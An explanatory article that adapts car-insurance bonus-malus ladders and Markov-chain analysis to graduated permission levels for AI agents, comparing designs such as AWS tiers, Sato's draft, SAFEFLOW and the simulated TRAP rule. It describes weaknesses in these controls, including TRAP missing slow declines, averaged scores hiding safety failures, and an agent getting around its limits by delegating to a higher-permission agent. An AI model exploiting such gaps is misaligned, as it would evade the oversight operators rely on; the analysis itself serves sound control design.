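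A period also has to contain enough work. A careless refund agent that took only ten actions a week would have a clean week 99% of the time, so it would gain permissions while doing little work. According to Milliman, a Latvian motor policyholder cannot move to a better class without at least 275 insured days in the year. The refund company could count a clean week only once the agent has taken 200 actions.

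Demotion can happen before the review period ends. Insurers reclassify drivers at renewal, but software can withdraw a permission within seconds. Suppose an agent develops a fault that spoils one action in 20, and its first incident comes midweek. It would have about five more incidents before a weekly review.

### Larger demotions for worse incidents

The refund company ordinarily demotes an agent by one level, but a serious incident may justify a larger drop. Lemaire found in 1998 that Korea was the only country whose ladder considered a claim's severity, with two categories for property damage and 14 for injuries. *SAFEFLOW* bases the demotion on what the agent mishandled. An agent that misuses information of a certain sensitivity loses access to everything that sensitive, however high its previous level.

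A milder rule can sort risks better than a harsher one. Oh and colleagues compared a rule that penalizes a driver by one class for a small claim and two for a large one with a rule that penalizes by two and three. The milder rule generally gave premiums closer to the drivers' modelled risk. The researchers found this hard to explain in plain terms but suspected that the milder rule spread drivers more evenly over the classes. The result comes from one dataset, so an operator should test both kinds of rule on its own logs.

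A refund agent that pays a customer twice could drop one level, and one that sends customer data to a stranger could go back to level 1 immediately. The larger demotion is a precaution, since a single incident is weak evidence of how careful the agent generally is. The company accepts the lost work to avoid risking a second leak while it investigates.

### Margins that stop flickering

If an agent's score sits near a boundary, ordinary variation can move it back and forth between two levels. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, setting the threshold for moving up higher than the threshold for moving down. On AWS's scale of 0 to 100, for example, the third tier covers 71 to 90. An agent needs a score of 76 to enter that tier but stays there until its score falls to 71.

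The gap between the promotion and demotion limits should be wider than the jump in an agent's estimate that one ordinary incident causes. Suppose the refund company promoted agents whose credibility estimates were below 0.5 incidents per 1,000 actions. After 2,000 clean actions, an agent's estimate is 0.47, so it qualifies. One incident raises the estimate to 0.69. If the same limit applied to demotion, the agent would lose its new level and need about 1,700 more clean actions to regain it. With a demotion limit of 0.75, the agent would keep its level after one incident soon after promotion, but a second within about five weeks would demote it.

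*SAFEFLOW* has no such gap. A violation demotes the agent at once, but if the other 99 operations in its window succeeded and all 100 have equal weight, its estimate is still above 0.98. The agent would immediately qualify for promotion again. A waiting period after each demotion would fix this, as would a higher promotion threshold for recently demoted agents.

Margins also have a cost. The wider the gap, the longer a deteriorating agent keeps a level that it could no longer earn.

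### Decay during inactivity

Some designs lower an agent's score when it stops working. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes this. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expires in March 2027.

Sato gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1. They cover the accuracy of its stated confidence, its judgement about when to ask for help, its success in completing tasks, how rarely it has to undo its own work, and how well it adjusts after a refusal. Each score starts at 0.5 and returns towards 0.5 when the agent is inactive, with a half-life of 30 to 60 days:

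score after t days = 0.5 + (old score − 0.5) × 0.5^(t / half-life)

In Sato's example, an agent's score for asking for help falls from 0.88 to 0.69 after one half-life of 45 days. The lower score can only trigger a recommendation to review the agent's permissions, and the agent keeps its widest permissions throughout the gap.

Unlike an employee who gets rusty, an unused model doesn't forget how to issue refunds, but the work around it may change in 45 days. If the operator logs such changes and discounts the model's track record when they happen, also discounting it for elapsed time is only a backup for changes that nobody noticed.

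Sato's requirements conflict on whether an idle agent's bad record should fade too. One prohibits any score from rising without new evidence, while another has a score below 0.5 rise towards 0.5 over time. The first rule seems better.

### A safety floor

Averaging several scores can hide a dangerous weakness. AWS calculates its score from accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each) and efficiency (15%). An agent with zero for safety and perfect marks for everything else would still score 80, which would place it in the third tier, where agents can execute and modify things. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it loses its tier whatever its other scores are.

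The value of the floor matters a great deal, but AWS does not publish it. Its design also limits the safety score by the share of proposals that people reject, so an agent with 30% rejections can score at most 70 for safety. If that agent scored 70 for safety and had perfect scores elsewhere, its total would be 94. That is below the 96 needed to enter the top tier, but an agent already there would stay unless the safety floor were above 70.

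Sato avoids the problem by setting a separate minimum for each score. The average is for people to read, and operators may not use it alone to change an agent's permissions automatically. A promotion also requires at least 20 sessions, no declining trend in any score, and no seriously bad event in the past 30 days.

An agent could also get around its limits by passing work to another agent with wider permissions. AWS gives a delegated action the lowest level of any agent in the chain, so a refund agent at level 1 could not have a level 4 agent make a payment for it.

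### Who approves a promotion

Most of these designs make promotion slow and demotion fast because a wrong promotion does more harm than a wrong demotion. If the company wrongly demotes a careful agent, a person has to approve some refunds for a few weeks, but if it wrongly promotes a careless one, customers and the company bear the losses.

Weber and Taneja require a named person to authorise every promotion. Sato does too, and doesn't let any operator switch the requirement off. *HAIF* also requires someone to confirm that the team has enough people for the checks the wider tier needs. This is a good use of human approval, because the agent's record doesn't show future staffing. A person may also know that the vendor will soon replace the model or that the agent is about to receive a different task.

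Approval is less useful if it becomes a routine click. Suppose 100 refund agents start on the same day. After four weeks, about 57 of them, including 16 careless ones, will qualify for level 2 at the same time. Nobody can tell which agents are careless from 57 identical clean records. The company might let the rule decide promotions to level 2, where the largest possible loss is €50 per refund, and have a person approve only promotions to levels 3 and 4.

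*HAIF* lets any team member lower an agent's tier without formal approval. Sato lets an operator apply a reduction automatically only if its urgency is advisory, while more urgent reductions always wait for a person. This seems backwards, since an agent that has just broken a serious rule would keep its permissions until somebody answered the alert. It would be better to suspend the permission first and then ask a person whether to restore it.

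### Published designs compared

| Design | Levels | Promotion | Demotion | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Four tiers | Score at least 5 points above the tier's floor throughout 50 actions | Immediate, at the tier's floor or after a safety failure or detected attack | None |
| Sato | Three ceilings | Five scores above their limits, 20 sessions and a person's approval | A recommendation, which the operator can automate only if it is advisory | Invented example only |
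| Weber and Taneja | Four states for each skill | Low and falling correction rate, and a person's approval | Automatic when corrections or uncertainty exceed a limit | Small test of output quality |
| *SAFEFLOW* | Numbered trust levels | Estimated reliability above 0.98 | Immediate after a violation | Benchmarks of the whole system |

None of the four has published a test of its promotion and demotion rules. Weber and Taneja ran 40 to 60 prompts under each condition and had a language model grade the answers. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after they gave the system material on an expert's methods. Their experiment measured the quality of the answers and did not move any agent between permission levels.

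*SAFEFLOW* reports much larger tests. Across 332 scenarios with deceptive web pages, apps and system messages, ten models took unsafe actions in 56–79% of cases without the system and in none with it. But besides its promotion rule, the system labels every piece of information by trustworthiness and has a second model check what passes between components. The comparison switched all of these on or off together, so we can't tell how much the promotion rule contributed, if anything.

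Testing the rules would probably expose problems that are hard to see in a formula. Weber and Taneja keep a separate ladder for each skill, and a skill can advance only if its correction rate is lower than it was three review windows earlier. An agent that never needs a correction can't meet this condition, because its rate can't fall below zero. Suppose each window contains 200 refund actions and the reviewer catches every incident. A careful agent would meet the condition in about 5% of windows and a careless one in about 20%, because the careless agent more often has a bad window to improve on. The company could fix the rule by waiving the improvement requirement once the correction rate is low enough.

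### TRAP, a simulated promotion rule

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested the transition rule itself. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At regular intervals, it calculates a readiness score from three signals between 0 and 1:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

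Scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 mark the boundaries between levels. An agent with a trust of 0.68, a stability of 0.76 and a risk of 0.16 has a readiness of 0.536, which corresponds to level 3. The agent's actual level may differ, because TRAP changes it only through these steps:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops at once to the level for its new score, unless it is already at or below that level. The count towards promotion returns to zero.
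2. Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the upper boundary of the agent's level, the count rises by one. When it reaches three, the agent moves up one level and the count starts again.
3. Otherwise, the agent keeps its level and the count returns to zero.

An agent at level 3 therefore needs three consecutive readings of 0.70 or more to reach level 4. If its readiness fell from 0.60 to 0.30 in one interval, it would drop straight to level 1.

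Shihab and colleagues ran their simulation on 100 artificial histories rather than real agents. Each history contained trust, stability and risk signals over 100 intervals. The signals were steady for 40 intervals, worsened suddenly, and began to recover at interval 60. Every rule received the same histories, so differences in results came from the rules alone. The main comparison was a symmetric rule, which requires three readings in a row before moving an agent one level in either direction.

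After the sudden fault, TRAP demoted the agent within the same interval in all 100 histories, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. Once recovery began, TRAP first promoted the agent after 10.7 intervals on average, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. In the 99 histories where both rules promoted the agent again, TRAP did so earlier in 34 and at the same time in the other 65.

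TRAP's earlier promotions do not show that agents regained their old permissions sooner, because the measurement stops at the first step up. Both rules require the same three high readings, so TRAP can promote an agent sooner only if it has put that agent on a lower level, where the next boundary is easier to reach. TRAP also made 55.5% of its promotions while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the other rule.

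The choice of signal also mattered. When Shihab and colleagues applied TRAP's steps to the risk signal alone, 24% of promotions happened during the fault, compared with none when they used the combined score. As expected, raising the promotion margin from 0.03 to 0.07 delayed the first promotion from 9.2 to 12.6 intervals, and raising the required count from two to four delayed it from 9.5 to 11.7. Changing the size of drop that triggers a demotion from 0.05 to 0.15 made no difference, because the simulated fault lowered readiness by about 0.31 at once. An operator therefore can't use these tests to choose that threshold.

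### Why TRAP misses a slow decline

Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted the intervals, out of the 20 before recovery began, in which an agent held a higher level than its current readiness would justify.

| Length of the decline | Histories in which TRAP demoted the agent | Excess intervals, TRAP | Excess intervals, symmetric rule | Excess intervals if the level never changes |
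|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 100 of 100 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 4 of 100 | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 0 of 100 | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 intervals | 0 of 100 | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When readiness declined gradually, TRAP did about as badly as a fixed level. Its excess was slightly lower in the slowest decline only because readiness took longer to drop below the agent's level.

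The cause is in the first step of the rule. TRAP can demote an agent only by comparing each score with the previous one. Suppose an agent at level 3 loses 0.05 of readiness in every interval.

| Readiness | Level for that score | TRAP's level | Symmetric rule's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
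| 0.30 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

No single drop in readiness exceeds 0.10, so TRAP leaves the agent at level 3 even if its readiness keeps falling to zero. The symmetric rule compares readiness with the level's boundary and reacts after three readings below 0.45. An agent's level under TRAP depends on how it reached its score, so two agents with the same score can be several levels apart.

A smaller trigger would not solve this. When the decline is spread over 20 intervals, readiness falls by only about 0.015 per interval, which is no larger than its ordinary variation, so a trigger sensitive enough to detect the decline would constantly demote healthy agents.

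The obvious fix is a second trigger based on the score itself. TRAP would still demote an agent immediately after a sharp drop, and would also demote one whose readiness stayed below its level's boundary for several intervals. In the example, the agent would lose level 3 when its readiness reached 0.30. It should then go straight to level 1, the level for that score, because moving down one level at a time is part of why the symmetric rule is slow. Shihab and colleagues proposed combining the triggers but did not test the combination, so nobody has measured how much excess authority it would remove or how often it would demote an agent for a few unlucky readings.

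Other designs already have such a trigger. AWS demotes an agent when it reaches the floor of its tier, *HAIF* does so after two cycles with too many errors, and Weber and Taneja do so when the correction rate passes a limit. The insurance rule does not depend on sharp drops either, because every incident lowers the agent by one level, even if the previous week was just as bad. If a careful refund agent gradually became careless, it would be promoted less often and demoted more often, without a separate rule for slow decline.

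The refund company would still react much later than the simulated rules do. TRAP received a new score in every interval, and the simulated fault changed that score immediately. A refund agent that suddenly became careless would take four weeks on average to have its first bad week. Until then, its record would look the same, so no transition rule could respond to the change.

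## Computing where agents end up in the long run

A ladder's rules determine what happens to an agent after each week. The company also needs to know what share of its time each kind of agent will spend at each level in the long run. Actuaries use Markov chains to calculate this for drivers, and the same arithmetic works for agents.

The easiest ladder to solve by hand moves an agent up one level after every clean week and down two after a week with an incident. This "fast ladder" is more lenient than the refund ladder, which takes four clean weeks to promote an agent and demotes it one level after an incident.

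### Weekly moves as a Markov chain

On the fast ladder, next week's level depends only on this week's level and on whether the agent has an incident. A process with this property is a Markov chain. It makes no difference how the agent reached its present level. For a careful agent, which has an incident in 5% of weeks, the chances are:

| Level this week | Level 1 next week | Level 2 next week | Level 3 next week | Level 4 next week |
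|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 0 | 5% | 0 | 95% |

For a careless agent, 25% and 75% replace 5% and 95%.

A chain is irreducible if an agent can eventually get from any level to any other. It is aperiodic if visits to a level don't follow a fixed rhythm. A two-level ladder that moved every agent every week would fail the second condition, because an agent that started at level 1 would be there only in odd-numbered weeks. A chain with a finite number of levels that meets both conditions is ergodic. Ragulina uses an equivalent test, in which there must be some fixed number of periods after which an agent could be at any level, wherever it started. The fast ladder passes this test after three weeks.

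On an ergodic ladder, the share of time an agent spends at each level settles to a fixed value that doesn't depend on where the agent started. These shares form the stationary distribution, which also describes how a large group of similar agents is spread across the levels at a single moment. If one careful agent spends 90% of its time at level 4, about 90 of 100 careful agents will be there in any given week.

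### Solving for the long-run shares

Let p be the chance of a week with an incident, q the chance of a clean week, and π₁ to π₄ the shares of time agents spend at the four levels. Once these shares have settled, agents must arrive at each level as often as they leave it.

- Agents leave level 4 after an incident and arrive from level 3 after a clean week, so p × π₄ = q × π₃.
- Agents reach level 3 only after a clean week at level 2, so π₃ = q × π₂.
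- Agents leave level 1 after a clean week and fall to it from levels 2 and 3, so q × π₁ = p × (π₂ + π₃).

We can start by setting π₂ to 1. For a careful agent, π₃ is then 0.95, π₄ is 0.95 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 18.05, and π₁ is 0.10. The four values add up to 20.10, and dividing each by this total gives the shares.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 0.5% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
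| Careless agent | 12.7% | 21.8% | 16.4% | 49.1% |

For a larger ladder, a computer can find the long-run shares with one matrix calculation. Ragulina gives them as eᵀ(I − P + E)⁻¹, where P is the table of weekly chances, e is a column of ones, E is a square matrix of ones and I is the identity matrix.

Out of 50 careful and 50 careless agents, about 45 careful and 25 careless ones would hold the widest permissions at any given time. This is a poor result for the company, because more than a third of the agents paying refunds of up to €1,000 on their own would be careless. Running the ladder for longer would not change that share.

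### What stricter rules cost careful agents

Now suppose that any incident sends an agent back to level 1 and that each promotion takes three clean weeks. This reset ladder is a Markov chain only if its state includes the number of clean weeks as well as the level, which makes ten states. An agent is at level 4 exactly when its last nine weeks were all clean, which has probability q⁹, or 63% for a careful agent and 7.5% for a careless one.

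After nine weeks, the starting level has no effect, because an agent's level depends only on the last nine weeks. The textbook chapter *Bonus-Malus* describes a six-level insurance scale that works the same way. A driver with any claim goes to the most expensive level, and each clean year moves the driver down one level, so the starting level has no effect after five years.

The refund ladder also has a neat solution. Each level's share is r times the share of the level above it, where

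r = (1 − q⁴) / q⁴

A careful agent spends most of its time at the top permission level because its r is 0.23, while a careless agent, with an r of 2.2, spends most of its time at the bottom.

| | Fast ladder | Reset ladder | Refund ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean weeks for each promotion | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| After a week with an incident | Down two levels | Down to level 1 | Down one level |
| Careful agent's time at level 4 | 90% | 63% | 77% |
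| Careless agent's time at level 4 | 49% | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| Careless share of the agents at level 4 | 35% | 11% | 7% |
| Average weeks to regain level 4, careful agent | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Average weeks to regain level 4, careless agent | 4 | 49 | 68 |

Replacing the fast ladder with the reset ladder removes most careless agents from level 4, but it also cuts the share of time careful agents spend there by 27 percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable, since careful agents also have occasional incidents, and a single incident looks the same whichever kind of agent caused it. But the loss can be smaller, because the refund ladder keeps careful agents at level 4 for more of the time than the reset ladder does, while admitting fewer careless ones.

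The last two rows of the table show why. A careful agent stays at level 4 for an average of 20 weeks before its next incident, while a careless one stays for 4 weeks. The share of time each spends at level 4 then depends on how long it takes to return. Demotion to level 1 delays both kinds of agent, but requiring several clean weeks in a row for promotion delays careless agents much more, because they rarely complete the run. A company that wants to separate careful agents from careless ones should therefore try slower promotion before harsher demotion.

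### From class prices to permissions

Once an insurer knows how drivers will be distributed across classes in the long run, it has to price each class. Ragulina credits the usual method to Norberg. Let Θ be a driver's true risk relative to the average, so that a driver with Θ = 1.5 has 50% more claims than average. Everyone in a class pays the same multiple of the base premium, called the relativity r. The insurer chooses each class's r to minimize the expected value of (Θ − r)². The mean of a group of numbers is the single value with the smallest average squared error, so each class's relativity is the average Θ of its drivers once the distribution has settled. The relativities then average 1 across all drivers, which keeps the insurer's income in balance.

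*Bonus-Malus* gives an example of a three-level scale in which half the drivers average 0.05 claims a year and half average 0.15. Drivers move down one level, to cheaper cover, after a year without claims, and up one level for each claim. From the lowest level to the highest, they pay 97%, 124% and 140% of the average premium. Nearly 90% of drivers end up on the lowest level, but their discount is only 3% because 47% of them are from the group with the higher claim rate.

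A company can calculate the same averages for its permission levels. With equal numbers of careful and careless agents, the average incident rates per 1,000 actions would be:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast ladder | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| Reset ladder | 1.21 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Refund ladder | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The company wanted agents to have a rate below 0.5 before it gave them wide permissions. On the fast ladder, even the agents at level 4 miss that target on average. The agents at levels 2 and 3 are also almost equally risky, so there is little reason to give them different permissions.

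The averages can also help set the size of each permission. If every incident lost the largest refund the agent could pay, level 4 of the refund ladder, with its €1,000 limit, would lose an average of €340 per 1,000 actions. The average loss would be the same at level 3 with a limit of about €460, and at level 2 with a limit of about €265. The company's actual limits are much tighter, at €200 for level 3 and €50 for level 2. They could still be right if the company has little confidence in its estimated incident rates, but the differences in those rates between levels don't justify them.

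Norberg's method doesn't guarantee that the averages come out in the right order. Payandeh Najafabadi and Sakizadeh (2018), in *Designing an Optimal Bonus-Malus System Using the Number of Reported Claims*, point out that a better class can have a higher relativity than a worse one. An operator whose averages are out of order is rewarding the wrong agents. This can't happen if the ratio of careless to careful agents falls with every step up the ladder, as it does on all three ladders here. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property, and Ágoston and Papp (2025) study it in *Stationary probabilities and the monotone likelihood ratio in bonus-malus systems*.

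Insurers also have to avoid charging for the same risk twice. A young man pays a higher starting premium because of his age and sex, and then tends to have more claims, which move him into a more expensive class. According to *Double-Counting Problem of the Bonus-Malus System*, this makes drivers in high-risk groups pay too much. It usually happens because insurers fix the starting premium first and then adjust only the multiplier for each class, so the paper proposes choosing both together. In an example from *Bonus-Malus*, once the starting premium reflects the driver's characteristics, the surcharge in the worst class of the six-level scale falls from 67% to 43% and the discount in the best class from about 30% to 20%.

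The refund company would make this mistake if it set lower limits for agents that change orders because their work is risky, and then put them on the same ladder as refund agents. With 2.0 incidents per 1,000 actions, they would spend most of their time at level 1 of a ladder whose limits were already low. The company could instead compare their incident rate with the normal rate for that work, or keep the common ladder without lowering the limits in advance.

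### How strongly a ladder responds to risk

Loimaranta (1972), in *Some Asymptotic Properties of Bonus Systems*, proposed a measure called efficiency for comparing ladders. If P is a driver's average premium in the long run and λ is the driver's claim frequency, then

efficiency = (relative change in P) / (relative change in λ)

Suppose one driver has 0.10 claims a year and another has 0.11. The efficiency is 1 if the second driver pays 10% more in the long run, and 0.2 if they pay 2% more. An insurer wants a value close to 1, so that premiums rise in proportion to risk.

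Real ladders fall well short of that. *A Comparative Analysis of 30 Bonus-Malus Systems* (Lemaire and Zi, 1994) simulated the ladders of 22 countries, including some that had recently been replaced, for a driver averaging 0.10 claims a year.

| Ladder | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Switzerland (new) | 0.449 |
| Finland (new) | 0.403 |
| Germany (new) | 0.257 |
| France | 0.200 |
| Spain | 0.079 |
| Brazil | 0.011 |
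| Italy (old) | 0.001 |

Under every one of these systems, careful drivers subsidise careless ones. In Brazil, a driver with 10% more claims would pay about 0.1% more.

For permissions, the share of time at level 4 can replace the premium. A value of 0.9 in the next table means that an agent with 10% more incidents spends about 9% less time at level 4.

| | At 0.26 incidents per 1,000 | At 0.5 per 1,000 | At 1.44 per 1,000 |
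|---|---|---|---|
| Fast ladder | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Reset ladder | 0.47 | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| Refund ladder | 0.32 | 0.87 | 3.9 |

An operator should aim for a strong response around its limit and a weak one well below it, whereas an insurer aims for 1 everywhere. The company, whose limit is 0.5, has no reason to restrict an agent because its rate rose from 0.20 to 0.26, since both are acceptable. The refund ladder responds about as strongly as the reset ladder at the limit, but less strongly to differences between good agents.

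### Crowding in the best classes

Like Italy's drivers, Brazil's crowd into the cheapest class. Lemaire calculates the stationary distribution for Brazil's seven classes at 0.10 claims a year and finds 89% of drivers in the best class and 9% in the next. The premium scale runs from 65 to 100, but the average driver pays 65.65.

Lemaire and Zi measured crowding by placing the average long-run premium on a scale where the cheapest class is 0% and the most expensive 100%. Only Kenya, Spain and Malaysia scored above 20%, and all three remove the driver's entire discount after a claim. Italy's old ladder scored 0.01%. But spreading drivers across classes doesn't guarantee that their premiums reflect their risk. Spain came second on this measure but had an efficiency of only 0.079.

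Actual figures from Belgium show the same crowding. *Bonus-Malus* explains that the 1971 ladder would keep drivers spread out only if they averaged about one claim every three years. Claim frequency was already below that in 1971, at 22% a year, and fell to 10% during the decade. By 1987, 57% of policyholders were in the best class and only 1% paid more than the base premium. Belgium introduced a longer and harsher ladder in 1992. At the end of 1999, half of the policyholders were in its best class and again only 1% paid more than the base premium.

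The Belgian case is a warning to the refund company about fixed rules. If better models cut every agent's incident rate by two thirds, careless refund agents would have 0.48 incidents per 1,000 actions and spend more than half their time at level 4 of the refund ladder. That would be correct if 0.5 incidents per 1,000 actions were still the right limit. But if the company had raised its standards, it would have to change the ladder too.

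### Shares before the ladder has settled

A ladder may never reach its stationary distribution. Lemaire measured how far ladders in four countries were from theirs by summing the absolute differences between the current and long-run shares at each level. The result ranges from 0 to 2, with 0 meaning that the ladder has reached its stationary distribution. The Belgian ladder starts at 1.99 and is still at 0.42 after 30 years. As of 1998, no country had kept the same ladder for 30 years.

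Agents have a similar problem on a shorter timescale if the company discards the record with every new model, perhaps every 13 weeks.

| Average share of time at level 4 | First 13 weeks | First year | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast ladder, careful agent | 68% | 84% | 90% |
| Fast ladder, careless agent | 36% | 46% | 49% |
| Reset ladder, careful agent | 19% | 52% | 63% |
| Reset ladder, careless agent | 2.3% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
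| Refund ladder, careful agent | 4% | 55% | 77% |
| Refund ladder, careless agent | 0.2% | 3.8% | 5.6% |

Over a year, the refund ladder still does better than the reset ladder for both kinds of agent, but over 13 weeks the refund ladder keeps nearly all agents from reaching level 4. A company that expects frequent releases should either carry part of the record over to the new model or choose a ladder that agents can climb faster. It should also compare ladders over the time its models stay in use.

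*The Efficiency of a Bonus-Malus System* (De Pril, 1978) defines the efficiency of such a system over a finite period. *Bonus-Malus* describes Lemaire's version, which gives early years more weight than later ones. It depends on the starting class, so an insurer can use it to choose one for new drivers.

New arrivals also change the share of agents at each level. Lemaire and Zi note that new drivers constantly enter in expensive classes, which raises the average premium above what the average long-standing driver pays. A company that keeps adding agents will likewise have a larger share of them at level 1 than the stationary distribution predicts, so it should weight its calculation by how long its agents have been running.

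### Ladders on which the past never fades

If bans are permanent, the long-run shares don't distinguish careful agents from careless ones. Suppose the company permanently bans an agent after one serious incident, and one incident in 100 is serious. Every agent will eventually have a serious incident, so the stationary distribution puts 100% of both groups in the banned state. The time agents take to get there is more informative, since about 13% of careful agents and 53% of careless ones would be banned after five years. A ban may still be the right response to a fault that nobody can repair, but the company should expect to lose some careful agents to it.

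A level can also become a permanent ban by accident. The company counts a clean week only if the agent takes at least 200 actions. If agents at level 1 received only 20 requests a week, with one action for each, they would never complete a clean week and so would never leave that level. Dropping the minimum would let careless agents climb because they had little work. The company could avoid both problems by counting clean actions instead of weeks, so that agents with little work could still climb, but more slowly.

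A ladder can still be ergodic when the incident rate changes with the level, but the change affects where agents end up in the long run. Payandeh Najafabadi and Sakizadeh account for this by using each level's own claim rate in that level's row of the table of moves. For example, a refund agent that handles small refunds well and large ones badly might have an incident in 5% of weeks at levels 1 to 3 and in 25% of weeks at level 4.

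This agent belongs at level 3, but it wouldn't stay there on any of the ladders. It would spend 64% of its time at level 4 on the fast ladder, 41% on the refund ladder and 25% on the reset ladder. On the refund ladder, it would be promoted to level 4 about five times a year, stay for four weeks on average and then be demoted. Each time, its good work on smaller refunds would outweigh the same failure with large ones. A simple fix is to store the level at which each incident happened and require a longer clean run before each new attempt at that level.

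### Two identical agents, three levels apart

Shihab and colleagues tested how much an agent's history can affect its level under TRAP, their simulated promotion rule. For each of 50 combinations of trust, stability and risk, they constructed histories that passed through different levels but ended in that combination. In all 50 cases, agents with the same combination could end up three levels apart. For example, an agent with a readiness score of 0.536 could be at level 0 or level 3.

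The researchers built these histories to bring out the difference, so the histories show what can happen but not how often. An earlier set of constructed histories showed no difference because none included agents at level 3. In ordinary simulated runs, about half of the conditions that recurred did so at two or more levels, even when the researchers grouped conditions very finely. Part of that overlap arises because an agent tends to keep its level within a run.

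If conditions stayed steady, the gap would narrow but not close. At a constant readiness of 0.536, TRAP's rule would promote the agent at level 0 to level 1 after three readings and to level 2 after six. It would stop there, because promotion to level 3 requires a score of 0.55. The other agent would remain at level 3, and one that had reached level 4 earlier would remain at level 4, since TRAP demotes an agent only after a sharp drop. Two agents with the same readiness could therefore stay two levels apart indefinitely.

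Under an ergodic rule, two refund agents with the same incident rate may hold different levels this week, but only because of recent luck, and over a long period they will spend the same share of time at each level. TRAP is not ergodic, so the difference lasts until conditions change enough to move one of the agents. Shihab and colleagues suggest letting an inherited level fade when conditions are stable, but they have not tested this.

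### How much an operator should forget

A ladder has the advantage that an unlucky month doesn't restrict a good agent for years, but it achieves this by discarding evidence. On the reset ladder, nine clean weeks take an agent to level 4 whether it had one bad week or 12 in the rest of the year.

If incidents are independent, the refund company could use the discarded evidence to classify almost every agent correctly by counting its incidents over a year. Only 0.7% of careful agents would have eight or more, and only 1.8% of careless agents would have seven or fewer. By comparison, even the refund ladder keeps careful agents below level 4 for 23% of the time.

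The count can't replace the ladder, because it takes a year to collect and assumes the agent hasn't changed, but the company could use both. The ladder would respond to the past few weeks, and the company would use the count to keep any agent with eight or more incidents in the past 52 weeks out of level 4, even if its recent record was clean. After a repair or a new model, the company would give the count less weight, as it does the rest of the record.

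A record that never fades, by contrast, responds too little to new incidents. After five years without an incident, a refund agent's credibility estimate would be 0.038 incidents per 1,000 actions, and one incident would raise it only to 0.056. The agent could get considerably worse before the estimate passed any limit. If the record is meant to influence a person's behavior, that person would also have little reason to stay careful.

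Economists have studied this problem in markets where customers see only imperfect evidence of a seller's effort. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that a seller who imitates a reliable one cannot keep up the reputation forever. When customers are almost certain that the seller is reliable, one bad result hardly changes their minds, so the seller is tempted to cut corners. The bad results add up, and customers eventually learn that the seller is not the reliable kind.

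In *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (2011), Ekmekci showed how to avoid this. A central body sees all the results but shows customers only one of a limited number of ratings, so customers can never become certain about the seller. With suitable rules for moving between ratings, the seller always has something to lose from a bad result, and the reputation can last. A permission ladder also reduces a long record to a few levels, and an incident at level 4 has the same consequences for an agent after five clean years as after five clean weeks. But Ekmekci's result depends on the seller caring about future ratings, so it applies to agents only if someone behind the agent cares about its future level.

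## Checking whether anyone behaves better because of the record

Experience rating can reduce losses by sorting, which gives less risky parties better terms, and by motivating each party to take more care. The calculations for the refund agents have covered only sorting, because they assume that each agent's incident rate stays the same and that the ladder changes only how much the agent may do. Car insurers hope for both effects, and economists have tried for decades to measure them separately.

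A driver who has just had an accident is probably riskier than average and so more likely to have another. But that driver may also have more to lose from a second accident, and so may drive more carefully. A researcher who looks only at drivers' histories can't separate these opposing effects, which makes it difficult to tell whether the record makes anyone drive better. The best evidence comes from a change in the penalty that is unrelated to any driver's own past.

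### Higher penalties for Chinese drivers

China made such a change in 2015 and 2016, when the regulator raised the cost to drivers of a claim on voluntary car insurance in three groups of provinces and cities, one group at a time. The reform cut the premium for drivers with three years free of claims from 70% of the base premium to 60%. One claim still put them back to 100%, so the increase after a claim grew by a third, from 30% to 40% of the base premium. Li and Zheng (2024), in *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets*, compared regions that had switched with regions that had not yet switched, using data on more than 7 million policies for about 1.7 million vehicles.

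| Type of claim | Change in monthly claims | Change in average claim |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, for damage to other people | −28% | Almost none |
| Collision, for damage to the driver's own car | −52% | Up by 600–700 yuan |

Li and Zheng interpret the fall in liability claims as safer driving, because a driver who has damaged someone else's car has little choice about claiming. The average claim also hardly changed. If more drivers had been paying the other party privately, they would have done so mostly for small amounts, and the average of the remaining claims would have risen.

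Drivers can pay for damage to their own cars themselves instead of reporting it. Small claims fell the most, as one would expect if drivers report only losses above some threshold, which is how *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the decision. Li and Zheng subtract the 28% from the 52% fall in collision claims and attribute the remaining 24 percentage points, about 46% of the fall, to drivers not reporting. This assumes that safer driving reduced both kinds of accident equally.

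The subtraction is only an approximation when the changes are this large. For every 100 collision claims drivers filed before, safer driving alone would have reduced the number to 72. They filed 48, so they reported a third fewer of the accidents they still had.

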